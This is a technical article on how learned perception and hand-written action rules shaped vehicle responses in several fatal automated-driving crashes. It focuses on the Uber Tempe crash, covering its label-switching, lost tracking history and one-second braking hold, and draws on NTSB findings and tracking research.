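# Hand-written action rules and learned perception in fatal automated-driving crashes

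## How an automated car gets from sensor signals to braking

In an automated car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. It usually uses two kinds of software. Learned perception, which engineers train on large sets of examples, turns signals from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses) into objects with labels, positions and speeds. Action rules, which engineers write themselves, determine whether the car brakes, steers, gives a warning, waits or does nothing, based on the software's current picture of the road.

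There are good reasons to use learned perception with hand-written action rules. Nobody has managed to write a description of what every pedestrian looks like, but a limit on how hard the car may brake fits on one line, and an engineer can check it. However, a rule can only use the information that perception supplies. In several fatal crashes, a rule that looked reasonable by itself received perception output that was late, uncertain or changing from moment to moment, and the car did not brake in time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has reconstructed parts of some of these crashes to a fraction of a second.

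### From the kerb to the brakes

A car travelling at 30 mph covers a little over 13 metres a second. If a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead, the car will reach her in about three seconds. It needs some 13 metres to stop under hard braking, so the software must start braking within roughly two seconds.

An automated car's cameras record images, while its radar and lidar send out radio waves and laser light and time the echoes. Uber's test car, which struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, had a roof-mounted lidar with a range of more than 100 metres, eight radars and eleven cameras, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Cars on sale to the public often have fewer sensors. The two Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024 relied on radar and one forward-facing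 camera to detect obstacles, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The raw sensor data consists of patches of colour and points at measured distances, with nothing yet identified as a pedestrian.

The software now has to distinguish that cluster from the pavement and the parked cars and give it a label, called its classification. Uber's system in the Tempe crash had four: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for anything unknown. It also had to combine data from its different sensors into one estimate, a step known as sensor fusion, which requires designers to decide which sensor counts most when they disagree. Uber's software ranked some sensors above others and gave more weight to recent observations.

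A label and a position do not yet show that the woman is about to be in the way. At the first instant she is at the kerb, about a metre to the side of the car's path, and only her movement distinguishes her from someone waiting for a bus. The software therefore stores her successive positions, called her tracking history, and calculates her speed and direction from them. At an ordinary walking pace she covers about 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Measurement error can obscure a change that small, so a longer run of readings is much more reliable than a single pair. Radar is good at measuring how fast something approaches or recedes, but it helps less here because she is moving sideways.

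The software uses the tracking history to predict where she will be over the next few seconds. It may also make assumptions about what objects of that kind usually do. The Tempe software did this by assigning goals. For example, it would normally assign an object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. The label therefore affects the prediction, and in the Tempe car a change of label also made the software stop using the object's tracking history.

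The planner then compares her predicted path with the car's own and changes the plan if the two cross. With plenty of room, easing off the accelerator may be enough, but here the car should brake. Before the plan reaches the brakes, further rules may limit how hard the car can brake and how quickly the braking can build up, or set how certain a detection must be before an emergency stop. The whole process repeats many times a second with new data.

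### Which parts are learned

Classification is the step best suited to learned software. In 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, while running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, examined the car's automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard by itself when a collision appears imminent. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the camera's processor classified targets using a large dataset of images of the rear ends of vehicles, so this step appears to have been learned. The system then braked only if the camera and the radar agreed, which is an action rule.

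The trailer was crossing the road, so the camera faced its side. Side views were not true targets in the dataset, and the radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The camera and radar therefore did not agree on a target, and AEB neither warned nor braked, which is how the agreement rule was meant to work.

A learned classifier's output can also change when the object has not, which matters for the rules downstream. For each new image or laser scan, a typical classifier computes a score for each possible label and reports the label with the highest score. Suppose the woman at the kerb is pushing a bicycle. In one scan "pedestrian" might score 45 and "bicyclist" 43. A tenth of a second later a few more laser points land on the bicycle frame, and this small change in the scores is enough to switch the label to "bicyclist". Distance, poor light, partial concealment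 and objects that were rare in the training examples all tend to bring the scores closer together. Fusion can make the label less stable when the camera data favour one label and the lidar data another. Engineers can reduce this switching by averaging over several scans, but the software then responds later to a real change.

In Tempe the label alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other" in about one second. The mechanism just described may well have caused this, but the NTSB did not specify which parts of the perception software Uber had trained. Nor did it specify whether the software that attached confidence values to detections in the Fords was trained. Crash reports seldom explain how a component was built, so whether it was learned or hand-written must sometimes be inferred. The inference is safer for the rules than for perception, because training is unlikely to produce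 a fixed one-second delay or a 65 mph cut-off, and in both cases the company explained its choice to investigators.

### False alarms and missed hazards

A pedestrian may stand at the kerb with one foot in the road, waiting for a gap in the traffic. If a car brakes for everyone who does this, it will repeatedly stop for people who were never going to cross, and the driver behind may not be ready. Detecting a hazard that does not exist is called a false alarm, and braking because of one is called phantom braking. If the car instead waits until the pedestrian is clearly walking, it will avoid those stops but sometimes brake too late, which is called a missed hazard. The term also covers cases where the software detects an object but does not treat it as dangerous.

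With the same sensors and classifier, engineers can mostly only trade false alarms for missed hazards, or the reverse. If they require more certainty before the car brakes, false alarms fall and missed hazards rise. They can reduce both errors by improving perception, but not by making the action rule stricter or laxer.

The right balance between missed hazards and false alarms depends on what the car will do in response. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to a hazard ahead and does not brake, so a mistaken alert is only briefly irritating, whereas a mistaken emergency stop on a motorway could cause a crash. The Fords' thresholds reflected this difference. Their software graded a fused camera-and-radar detection from 0 to 5, and AEB required a 5, while the NTSB found no such threshold for FCW. Ford also cited false alarms as its reason for a rule in adaptive cruise control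 (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead. Above 65 mph, ACC does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have only ever registered as stationary.

### Test operators and ordinary drivers

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are at Level 2, or partial automation, which means the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This applies even on the motorways where BlueCruise allows hands-free driving. According to the standard, a Level 2 system will fail to recognise or respond to some events.

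Unlike the Ford and Tesla systems, the one Uber was developing in its Tempe car was meant to do all the driving on routes mapped beforehand, including lane changes, turns and traffic lights. Because the system was unfinished, a test operator sat behind the wheel. She was an employee with three weeks' training, whereas a Ford or Tesla driver is a customer with an owner's manual. She had covered that route 73 times in automated mode, and company procedure required her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

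In both arrangements, engineers wrote rules that rely on a person as the last safeguard. But people are poor monitors of automation, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which draws on decades of research from several industries. Even trained operators can fail at this. The operator in Tempe was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

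The two kinds of system also differ in how they trigger braking. In the Tempe car, a single planner controlled it. In a partially automated car, ACC, AEB and FCW each apply their own conditions to the same obstacle. Drivers of the Fords could switch AEB off and still use BlueCruise. Whether such a car "detected" a stopped vehicle may therefore depend on which function is meant.

### Who investigates, and with what evidence

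The NTSB says its task is to determine the probable causes of accidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. It does not assign fault or blame. Federal rules define its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB does not investigate every road death. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1131*, it investigates highway accidents that it selects in cooperation with a state. Because the investigated crashes are hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how often automated cars crash.

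NHTSA writes binding vehicle standards, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls, while the NTSB can only make recommendations. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. In 2026, the NTSB closed recommendations from 2017 that the government define data on automated driving and require that it be recorded, classing the response as unacceptable.

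The Williston crash shows how different the two agencies' questions can be. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect or any incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed, though it said this was not a finding that no defect existed. Later that year the NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent partial automation from operating in conditions it was not designed for. These positions are compatible because a car can perform as designed and still kill its driver, in which case the design needs examining.

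How much anyone can learn about a design depends on what the car recorded. US rules for event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash, don't require any data about automation, so manufacturers decide what else to record. The log Uber supplied for the Tempe crash is about as good as such evidence gets. It shows what the software had detected, how it had labelled each object and predicted its movement, and what it had planned.

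The Ford records are less complete. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module stored nothing about the crash, and NTSB investigators could not establish why, so it is unknown whether the sensors registered the stopped car. Another module showed that the driver had not disabled AEB, but that the software never requested it. In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module worked but kept only the last two seconds of data before impact, at five readings a second, and only for the vehicle it identified as directly ahead. It logged a request for a collision warning in the final fifth of a second, but not whether the driver received the warning. Investigators needed Ford's help to retrieve and decrypt the data.

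Even a complete log records what the software output at each moment, but not why a classifier assigned one label rather than another. Investigators also usually have only the company's word for what a rule was meant to do, which may be accurate but is a different kind of evidence from a recorded speed.

### The fatal crashes

Most of the evidence comes from six crashes. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) covers developmental systems, and Tempe is the only fatal crash among its completed cases. Two cases involving the robotaxi company Waymo, both from January 2026, were still open in April 2026. The five crashes other than Tempe involved partial automation. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the Williston crash. In Mountain View, California, the NTSB found that Autopilot steered a Tesla into the wedge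 of road between a motorway and its exit ramp, and the car hit a damaged crash barrier at 70.8 mph (CollisionWeek, 2020). In Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla struck a lorry that was crossing the highway, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019) reported that Autopilot was active and the driver's hands were off the wheel.

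Calling a rule "at issue" means that it bears on how the car responded, not that it was the probable cause of the crash. In Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia, the NTSB identified the probable cause as the inattention of the person at the wheel, compounded in Philadelphia by alcohol.

| Place | Year | System | Deaths | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida | 2016 | Tesla Autopilot (partial automation) | 1 | AEB brakes only if camera and radar agree |
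| Tempe, Arizona | 2018 | Uber developmental automated driving system | 1 | Tracking history dropped when the label changes; emergency braking held back for one second |
| Mountain View, California | 2018 | Tesla Autopilot (partial automation) | 1 | Cruise control keeps to the set speed when it detects no vehicle ahead |
| Delray Beach, Florida | 2019 | Tesla Autopilot (partial automation) | 1 | Probably braking designed for rear-end collisions, not crossing traffic (inferred from the likeness to Williston) |
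| San Antonio, Texas | 2024 | Ford BlueCruise (partial automation) | 1 | ACC does not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph; AEB needs high confidence |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | 2024 | Ford BlueCruise (partial automation) | 2 | The same two rules as in San Antonio |

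## How changing labels erased a pedestrian's movement in the Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The car had been in automated mode for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. It approached in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit and also Uber's maximum for tests in the city, and hit her at 39 mph.

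Herzberg was walking from the central reservation, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further up the road. Signs on the reservation prohibited crossing, although a decorative brick pattern there looked like a path (the city later replaced it with rocks). She wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. The NTSB counted her crossing among the contributing factors, but also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

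Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software tracked her from then until the collision and reported no sensor fault, but it didn't identify an emergency until 4.4 seconds after the radar first detected her.

### From first detection to emergency

Uber gave investigators a summary of the car's data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. The table below follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* (2019), the technical document behind the agency's final report. The table lists only changes, so each label and predicted path applies until the next row. "Static" means the software expected the object to stay in place. The "left lane" is the through lane next to the car's own.

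| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection; radar estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | First lidar detection, so no history and no speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane | Same label, so history and assigned goal both in use |
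| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other (lidar) | Static after each change, left lane when the label held | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | Same label, so history and assigned goal both in use |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's lane | New label, no history and no goal |
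| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path | New label and no history, but a goal assigned |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay still and planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking to the right, so the manoeuvre would have taken the car into her path. Three-tenths of a second later the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency and began its one-second hold on braking.

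A correct prediction would have helped most at about 3.9 seconds before impact. The car had just come out of a curve and was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, and Herzberg had just entered the left lane. Stopping from 45 mph in that distance takes an average deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared, which is well within ordinary braking. That figure is calculated from the recorded speed and distance and is not an NTSB finding.

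### Three rules behind the predictions

Whenever perception changed an object's label, the software stopped using that object's tracking history to generate new paths, a behavior called here the reclassification reset. Without that history, it had no record of movement to distinguish a walker from a lamp post. The old positions may have stayed in memory, since the NTSB records only that path prediction no longer considered them. Switching from one sensor to another had a similar effect. Radar had estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed.

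Once a label held, the software quickly resumed using the pedestrian's movement history. Lidar first labelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, and the software was using her history again by 2.5 seconds. But if that history began at the reset, it covered only a tenth of a second, which is too short to give a reliable direction for someone on foot.

Uber told investigators why its system delayed braking for one second, but the NTSB's account gives no reason for the reset. One plausible reason is that a changed label sometimes means the tracker has jumped from one object to another, so the old positions belong to something else. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) found that velocities taken from an object's track were worse than velocities taken from the frames on either side, because a track that jumped between objects included the jump in its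 velocity. A moving car could not use the second method unchanged, because it does not yet have the next frame. Discarding history is therefore sometimes reasonable, but a change of label is a poor signal for doing so. A sudden jump in position would be a better signal, and a person walking across a road doesn't cause such a jump.

The safety engineer Peter Ladkin criticised the reset in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), which he based on press coverage before the final report was out. He pointed out that an object whose label keeps alternating never acquires a reliable trajectory, so the software could not apply a rule such as "whatever we think it is, it is moving" towards a collision. He thought any decent process for identifying hazards would have caught this.

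A separate rule covered objects labelled "other". The software assigned them no goal and treated their current location as static. It did not treat them as possible obstacles unless that location was directly in the car's path. The NTSB explained that if the software had not identified an object, it could not infer the object's general direction of travel either. That is a sensible reason to assign no goal, but a weak reason to ignore measured movement, because a sensor can register that something is moving without a label. The rule caused delay even while the label was steady. The software labelled Herzberg "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, which was long enough to build up a tracking history, but it predicted a static path throughout.

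The remaining rule assigned goals to road users. The software generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. Nearly all of them do, and a vehicle's steering limits how far it can move sideways. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, and the software assigned them no goal when they were away from a crosswalk. Jaywalking was not a goal it could assign.

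The software could predict a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's observed velocity, but only if it continually detected the person and labelled them as a pedestrian. It never gave Herzberg that label. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk. Its later analysis says instead that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, which fits better with the rules the NTSB describes. Uber had reason to expect mid-block crossings. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course included motorised dummies that simulated them.

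### A steady label still gave the wrong path

The reset doesn't explain the whole failure, because the software also predicted her path wrongly when it kept her tracking history. At 3.9 seconds, the vehicle label had persisted, and the software used that history to predict that she would travel along the left lane. It made the same prediction at 2.5 seconds under the bicycle label.

The later case is more telling because the label held for about another second, and so did the prediction that she would stay in the left lane. At a walking pace she would have moved well over a metre sideways in that time, and by 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in the car's lane. Any sideways movement in the history did not change the predicted path, most likely because the assigned goal outweighed it.

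That explanation is an inference. The NTSB's analysis gives three reasons for the wrong prediction: the software never labelled the pedestrian correctly, it did not use her history across changes of label, and it had no jaywalking goal. It does not list the lane-following goal as a reason. The agency also cautions that path prediction depended on numerous factors beyond those in its table. The table supports this, since a new bicycle label produced a static prediction at 2.6 seconds before impact but an immediate lane-following prediction at 1.2 seconds. Investigators noted the second result but did not explain the difference.

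At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software again predicted that a bicycle would travel along a lane. This prediction triggered the emergency because the pedestrian was now in the car's own lane. None of the recorded predictions, including this one, had her walking across the road.

The rapid alternation between labels lasted 1.1 of the 4.4 seconds between first detection and the emergency. For most of the remaining time, the label was steady but the prediction was still wrong. Without the reset, a longer history might have outweighed the lane goal, but we cannot tell from the log. Uber later changed the software to keep the history and to allow for jaywalking. It simulated the crash with these and other changes together, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of the reset either.

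Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell, in a reply to Ladkin also headed *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), asked why collision avoidance needed detailed classification at all. He proposed sorting objects into two classes, those that are dangerous to hit and those that are not, such as windblown plastic bags. This would have removed the switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", since all three are dangerous to hit. But Driscoll doubted that software could soon tell blowing snow from a hard-packed drift, so even two classes would be difficult to separate. Labels also help software predict how an object will move. A car in a bend will probably follow the bend, and software that assumed it would continue in a straight line would often predict a collision with oncoming traffic. A rule without labels therefore seems more useful as a check on label-based prediction than as a replacement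 for it.

### Weighing all the labels

The Tempe software acted on one label at a time. An alternative is to keep every label in play, in proportion to how likely it is, and to keep the history regardless:

P(path | data) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c | data) × P(path | c, history)

Here c is a class, such as pedestrian or vehicle. P(c | data) is the probability that the object belongs to that class, given the sensor data. P(path | c, history) is the probability that an object of that class will take a particular path, given how it has moved so far. The software multiplies the two probabilities for each class and adds up the results.

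Suppose an object has been moving sideways across the road for two seconds, and its most likely label changes from "vehicle" to "other" between two frames. The numbers below are invented.

| Class | Probability in frame 1 | Probability in frame 2 | Chance of crossing, given class and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Other | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Bicycle | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
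| Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In frame 1, the chance of crossing is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.90, or about 47%. In frame 2, it is about 50%, so the prediction barely changes even though the top label does. The Tempe rules would have treated the same object as a vehicle following its lane in frame 1 and as a static unknown object in frame 2, with no chance of crossing in either.

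The formula doesn't correct bad assumptions about what each class does. If engineers fix the chance of crossing at zero for vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects, only the pedestrian row contributes, and the total falls to 9%. If they also set it at zero for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, the total is zero whatever weight the software gives each label. The 2.5-second prediction in Tempe suggests that a presumed goal can override observed movement even when the history is available. Someone still has to write the action rule that decides whether a 9% chance of crossing is enough to slow down.

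*Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes a working tracker of this kind. Each track has a probability for every class, and a separate predicted position and uncertainty for each class. When a new observation changes the probabilities, the track continues.

The class probabilities can also draw on earlier frames. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), a study of animal images, combines a classifier's outputs along each track by adding the logarithms of the probabilities. If ten frames favour "pedestrian" over "bicyclist" by a small margin, one frame that favours "bicyclist" by the same margin does not change the combined label. The method assumes that errors in different frames are independent given the true class. That assumption is doubtful on a road, because successive frames show the same object from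 nearly the same angle and may all be wrong in the same way.

### What a reset costs in time

A simplified model can show how much restarting an object's history delays its velocity estimate. Suppose a label persists from one frame to the next with probability q, independently each time, and the software needs k steady frames in a row before it has a usable velocity. Any label change resets the count to zero.

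Let E<sub>k</sub> be the average wait in frames. To reach k steady frames the software must first reach k − 1, which takes E<sub>k−1</sub> frames on average, and then observe one more. With probability q that frame completes the run. Otherwise the whole wait begins again. So E<sub>k</sub> = E<sub>k−1</sub> + 1 + (1 − q)E<sub>k</sub>, which works out as:

E<sub>k</sub> = (q<sup>−k</sup> − 1) / (1 − q)

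The table applies this to k = 5, with ten frames a second and a car travelling at 45 mph.

| Chance that the label persists (q) | Average wait in frames | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 6 | 0.6 s | 12 m |
| 0.9 | about 7 | 0.7 s | 14 m |
| 0.7 | about 16 | 1.6 s | 33 m |
| 0.5 | 62 | 6.2 s | 125 m |

When the classifier is fairly stable, the reset adds almost no delay, because the software has to wait at least five frames anyway. This may be why such a rule can look harmless in testing, where most objects are ordinary cars with steady labels. The wait grows steeply for objects that are hard to classify, and detecting movement matters most for those objects.

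The Tempe crash does not fit this model exactly. Herzberg's labels held for up to a second at a time and then alternated rapidly, so the changes were not independent, and the software resumed using history after fewer than five frames. Some trackers do require five detections for other purposes. The one in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a new track only after at least five matched detections and half a second. Unlike the model's reset rule, it counts total matches, so a miss does not return the count to zero. Collecting five matches in total takes 5/q frames on average, which is about 7 when q is 0.7, compared with 16 when they must be consecutive. Most of the delay in the example therefore comes from restarting the count after a miss rather than from requiring five observations.

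### Label switching in current perception systems

Labels still change from frame to frame in current research systems, though researchers have only recently begun to measure this routinely. Wang, Meng and colleagues argued in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) that standard accuracy scores did not capture stability over time, and proposed a Stability Index for detectors. The index covers an object's confidence score, position, size and heading, but not changes of label, which would have been the relevant measure in Tempe.

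The closest recent parallel comes from lidar sensors mounted on street infrastructure. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), the most frequent label over a track was correct for 47 of 48 road users. The exception was a cyclist riding straight at the sensor, whose narrow outline resembled a pedestrian's. Within a track, the label could still pass through several classes as the sensor saw more of the object and its estimated size grew, although a reference car was labelled "car" in 99.6% of frames. A system can therefore label 98% of tracks correctly overall and still give a planner several different labels for an object in the first moments of an encounter, when braking helps most. The paper suggests giving the classifier a memory of each object's earlier labels.

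Other studies measure label changes directly. *WASABI* (2026), which stabilises maps of lanes, measured a flicker rate of 3.9% for lane-boundary labels and reduced it to 2.7%, partly by taking a majority vote over ten frames. If 3.9% is the chance that a label changes from one frame to the next, q is about 0.96. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found much higher rates in drone images, where between 16% and 29% of pixels changed label between consecutive sampled frames, depending on the method. The study corrected for the drone's own movement in one method, and there it explained only a small part of the changes. Because the images were aerial, these figures are little guide to how often labels change in a car. For driving, *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* (2025) proposes a similar measure, the share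 of occupied points in space whose class changes over time.

None of these rates measures whether the labels are right. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition in vehicles, defines a flip rate as the proportion of consecutive observations in which the label of the same sign changes. It notes that a system that always gives the same wrong label is perfectly consistent. If the Tempe software had labelled Herzberg a vehicle throughout, its flip rate would have been zero. Judging by the 3.9-second prediction, it would probably still have projected her path along the lane.

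A person pushing a bicycle is also hard to fit into any fixed list of labels. For *MicroVision*, a dataset of street images from Gothenburg, Rasch and Pai (2026) instructed annotators to mark such a person as two objects, a pedestrian and a bicycle, and to reserve "cyclist" for someone riding one. Three people independently labelled a sample of the images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.92 for cyclists, 0.81 for pedestrians and 0.76 for stationary bicycles. Agreement was lower for small objects. Some instability therefore comes from the labelling task itself, and more data will not entirely remove it.

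Overlapping labels can cause other tracking errors. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles From A Bicycle* (2026) found that the detector sometimes drew several boxes around one vehicle, each with a different label, and that the tracker could treat these as several vehicles. The method therefore kept only the box with the highest confidence and discarded its near-duplicates before tracking. This preserves a single track but loses the information that the labels conflicted.

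A more direct response to unreliable labels is to rely on them less when deciding whether two detections are the same object. *NOVA* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for categories that were missing from a detector's training and whose predicted labels changed from frame to frame. It trains a small language model to judge whether a new detection continues an existing track, and replaces the class names of unfamiliar categories with "Unknown" so that the model has to use position, size and movement. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, a standard tracking score rose from 2.2% to 22.4% for unfamiliar categories and fell from 52.3% to 48.9% for familiar ones. The Tempe software also had a label for unknown objects, but it stopped predicting the movement of objects given that label, whereas NOVA relies more on their movement.

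Adding sensors helps when their weaknesses differ. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a tracker using only radar could not follow a person continuously because it misclassified objects and missed detections. A tracker using both radar and camera could, and it mixed up objects' identities about half as often as the systems in the control experiments. However, it also reported a person who wasn't there because of a false radar detection. The car in the Tempe crash combined lidar, radar and cameras, but this did not prevent the crash.

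A tracker also needs a rule for how long to keep an object's history when detections stop. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, keeps a confirmed object through at most two consecutive missed detections. In trials, windows of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes lingered. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) tested seven trackers on recordings made by a robot among pedestrians, giving every tracker the same detections. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still reported the right person in roughly the right place in 45% of cases, while five of the seven did so in fewer than 1%.

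Some trackers did much better once detections resumed. After gaps of about half a second, one tracker that had reported almost nothing during the gap reattached the correct identity in 79% of cases. Trackers like this stop reporting a position when they no longer have enough evidence for it, but they keep the old track and resume it when a matching detection appears. Others discard the track and start again. The Tempe reset resembled the second approach, even though the sensors were still detecting the pedestrian.

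Labels still matter in current trackers. In *CANMOT*, Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026) used a tracker that considers class in its first stage of matching, and they also varied by class how unpredictable they assumed an object's motion to be. Their most stable version made 190 identity switches on the nuScenes validation set, compared with 235 to 326 for three leading trackers, with about 84,000 to 86,000 correct detections each. They tuned their method on the same recordings they tested it on, which probably improved its results.

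The same study checked whether trackers estimate their own uncertainty accurately. A well-calibrated tracker's errors should exceed its own 95% limit about 5% of the time. For pedestrians, errors exceeded that limit 29% of the time in the best version of CANMOT and 94% of the time in the version tuned only for tracking accuracy. A planner that uses such estimates without correcting them will leave too little room for a pedestrian whose position or speed the tracker has got wrong, even if the tracker has kept her whole history.

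## The one-second hold on braking in the Tempe crash

Uber's software had not planned any braking for Elaine Herzberg until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was slowing slightly, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. When the software detected an emergency, after more than four seconds of changing labels and wrong predictions, a separate set of hand-written rules governed the car's response and held back its brakes for most of the remaining time.

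### The last second and a half

When the software made its plan to steer around her, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 28 metres away and travelling at 43.8 mph. Its stopping distance within the software's normal braking limits, calculated from the recorded speeds, was about 40 metres, so steering was the only ordinary option left. According to the NTSB, the plan remained valid for the next two data points.

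By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian. It was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The software classed the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period in which it held back braking. It did not alert the operator, who looked up from her phone at about this time.

The hold ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car at 40.5 mph and less than 4 metres from Herzberg. The danger remained, so the software sounded an alert and made a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which disengaged the automation. She braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

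It is unclear whether the gradual slowdown ever started, which the NTSB attributed to a slight communication delay in the system. The recorded speed fell from 40.5 to 39.0 mph between the alert and the operator's intervention, a steeper drop than in the second before. The slowdown may have begun by then, but two readings less than a fifth of a second apart are weak evidence.

### When the software could brake hard

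Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes. Braking at 7 m/s² is hard braking that takes about 16 mph off a car's speed every second. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration.

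The rules worked as follows:

- Can the car avoid the collision within both limits?
  - Yes: this is not an emergency, and the software slows or steers as usual.
  - No: this is an emergency. Hold back braking for one second, without an alert, while the software checks the hazard and looks for another path.
    - If the operator takes control, the automation disengages.
    - If the hazard disappears or proves false, the car drives on.
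    - If the hazard remains, can the car now avoid the collision within the same two limits?
      - Yes: brake, up to the limits.
      - No: sound an alert and slow down gradually.

The jerk limit made far more situations count as emergencies. From 43 mph, a car that reached a deceleration of 7 m/s² instantly would stop in about 27 metres. With the slow build-up, it would need about 40 metres. An obstacle 35 metres ahead was therefore an emergency under Uber's definition, although an average deceleration of 5.3 m/s² would have stopped the car in time.

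The definition also meant that the software would rarely reach the branch in which the car brakes after the hold. The software began a hold only when it could not avoid the collision within its limits. A second later, a car travelling at 43 mph would be about 19 metres closer to a stationary obstacle, which would then be even harder to avoid. The software could reach that branch only if something changed during the hold, such as a vehicle ahead speeding up or the software revising its estimate of where an object was going. This follows from the definitions, and the NTSB does not discuss it.

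If a real obstacle stayed where it was, the software would probably take the last branch, giving an alert and slowing the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car would therefore brake at up to 7 m/s² for a hazard just far enough away to avoid, but if the same hazard was a metre closer, it would do nothing for a second and then slow gently.

That would make sense only if all collisions were equally bad, but impact speed matters a great deal for pedestrians. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2025) analysed 202 pedestrian crashes to estimate how injury risk depends on impact speed and the height of the vehicle's front end. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of the study, gives the risk of serious injury from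 a car of median height as 9% at 15 mph and 52% at 35 mph. The risk rises more steeply with speed for a median pickup, so the figures for a car may understate the benefit of braking in an SUV like Uber's Volvo.

### Why Uber held back the brakes

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. A one-second wait gave such errors time to clear. If the danger was real, Uber expected the operator to recognise it and take over. The NTSB records no separate reason for the rule against braking only to reduce a crash's severity, though concern about false alarms could also explain it.

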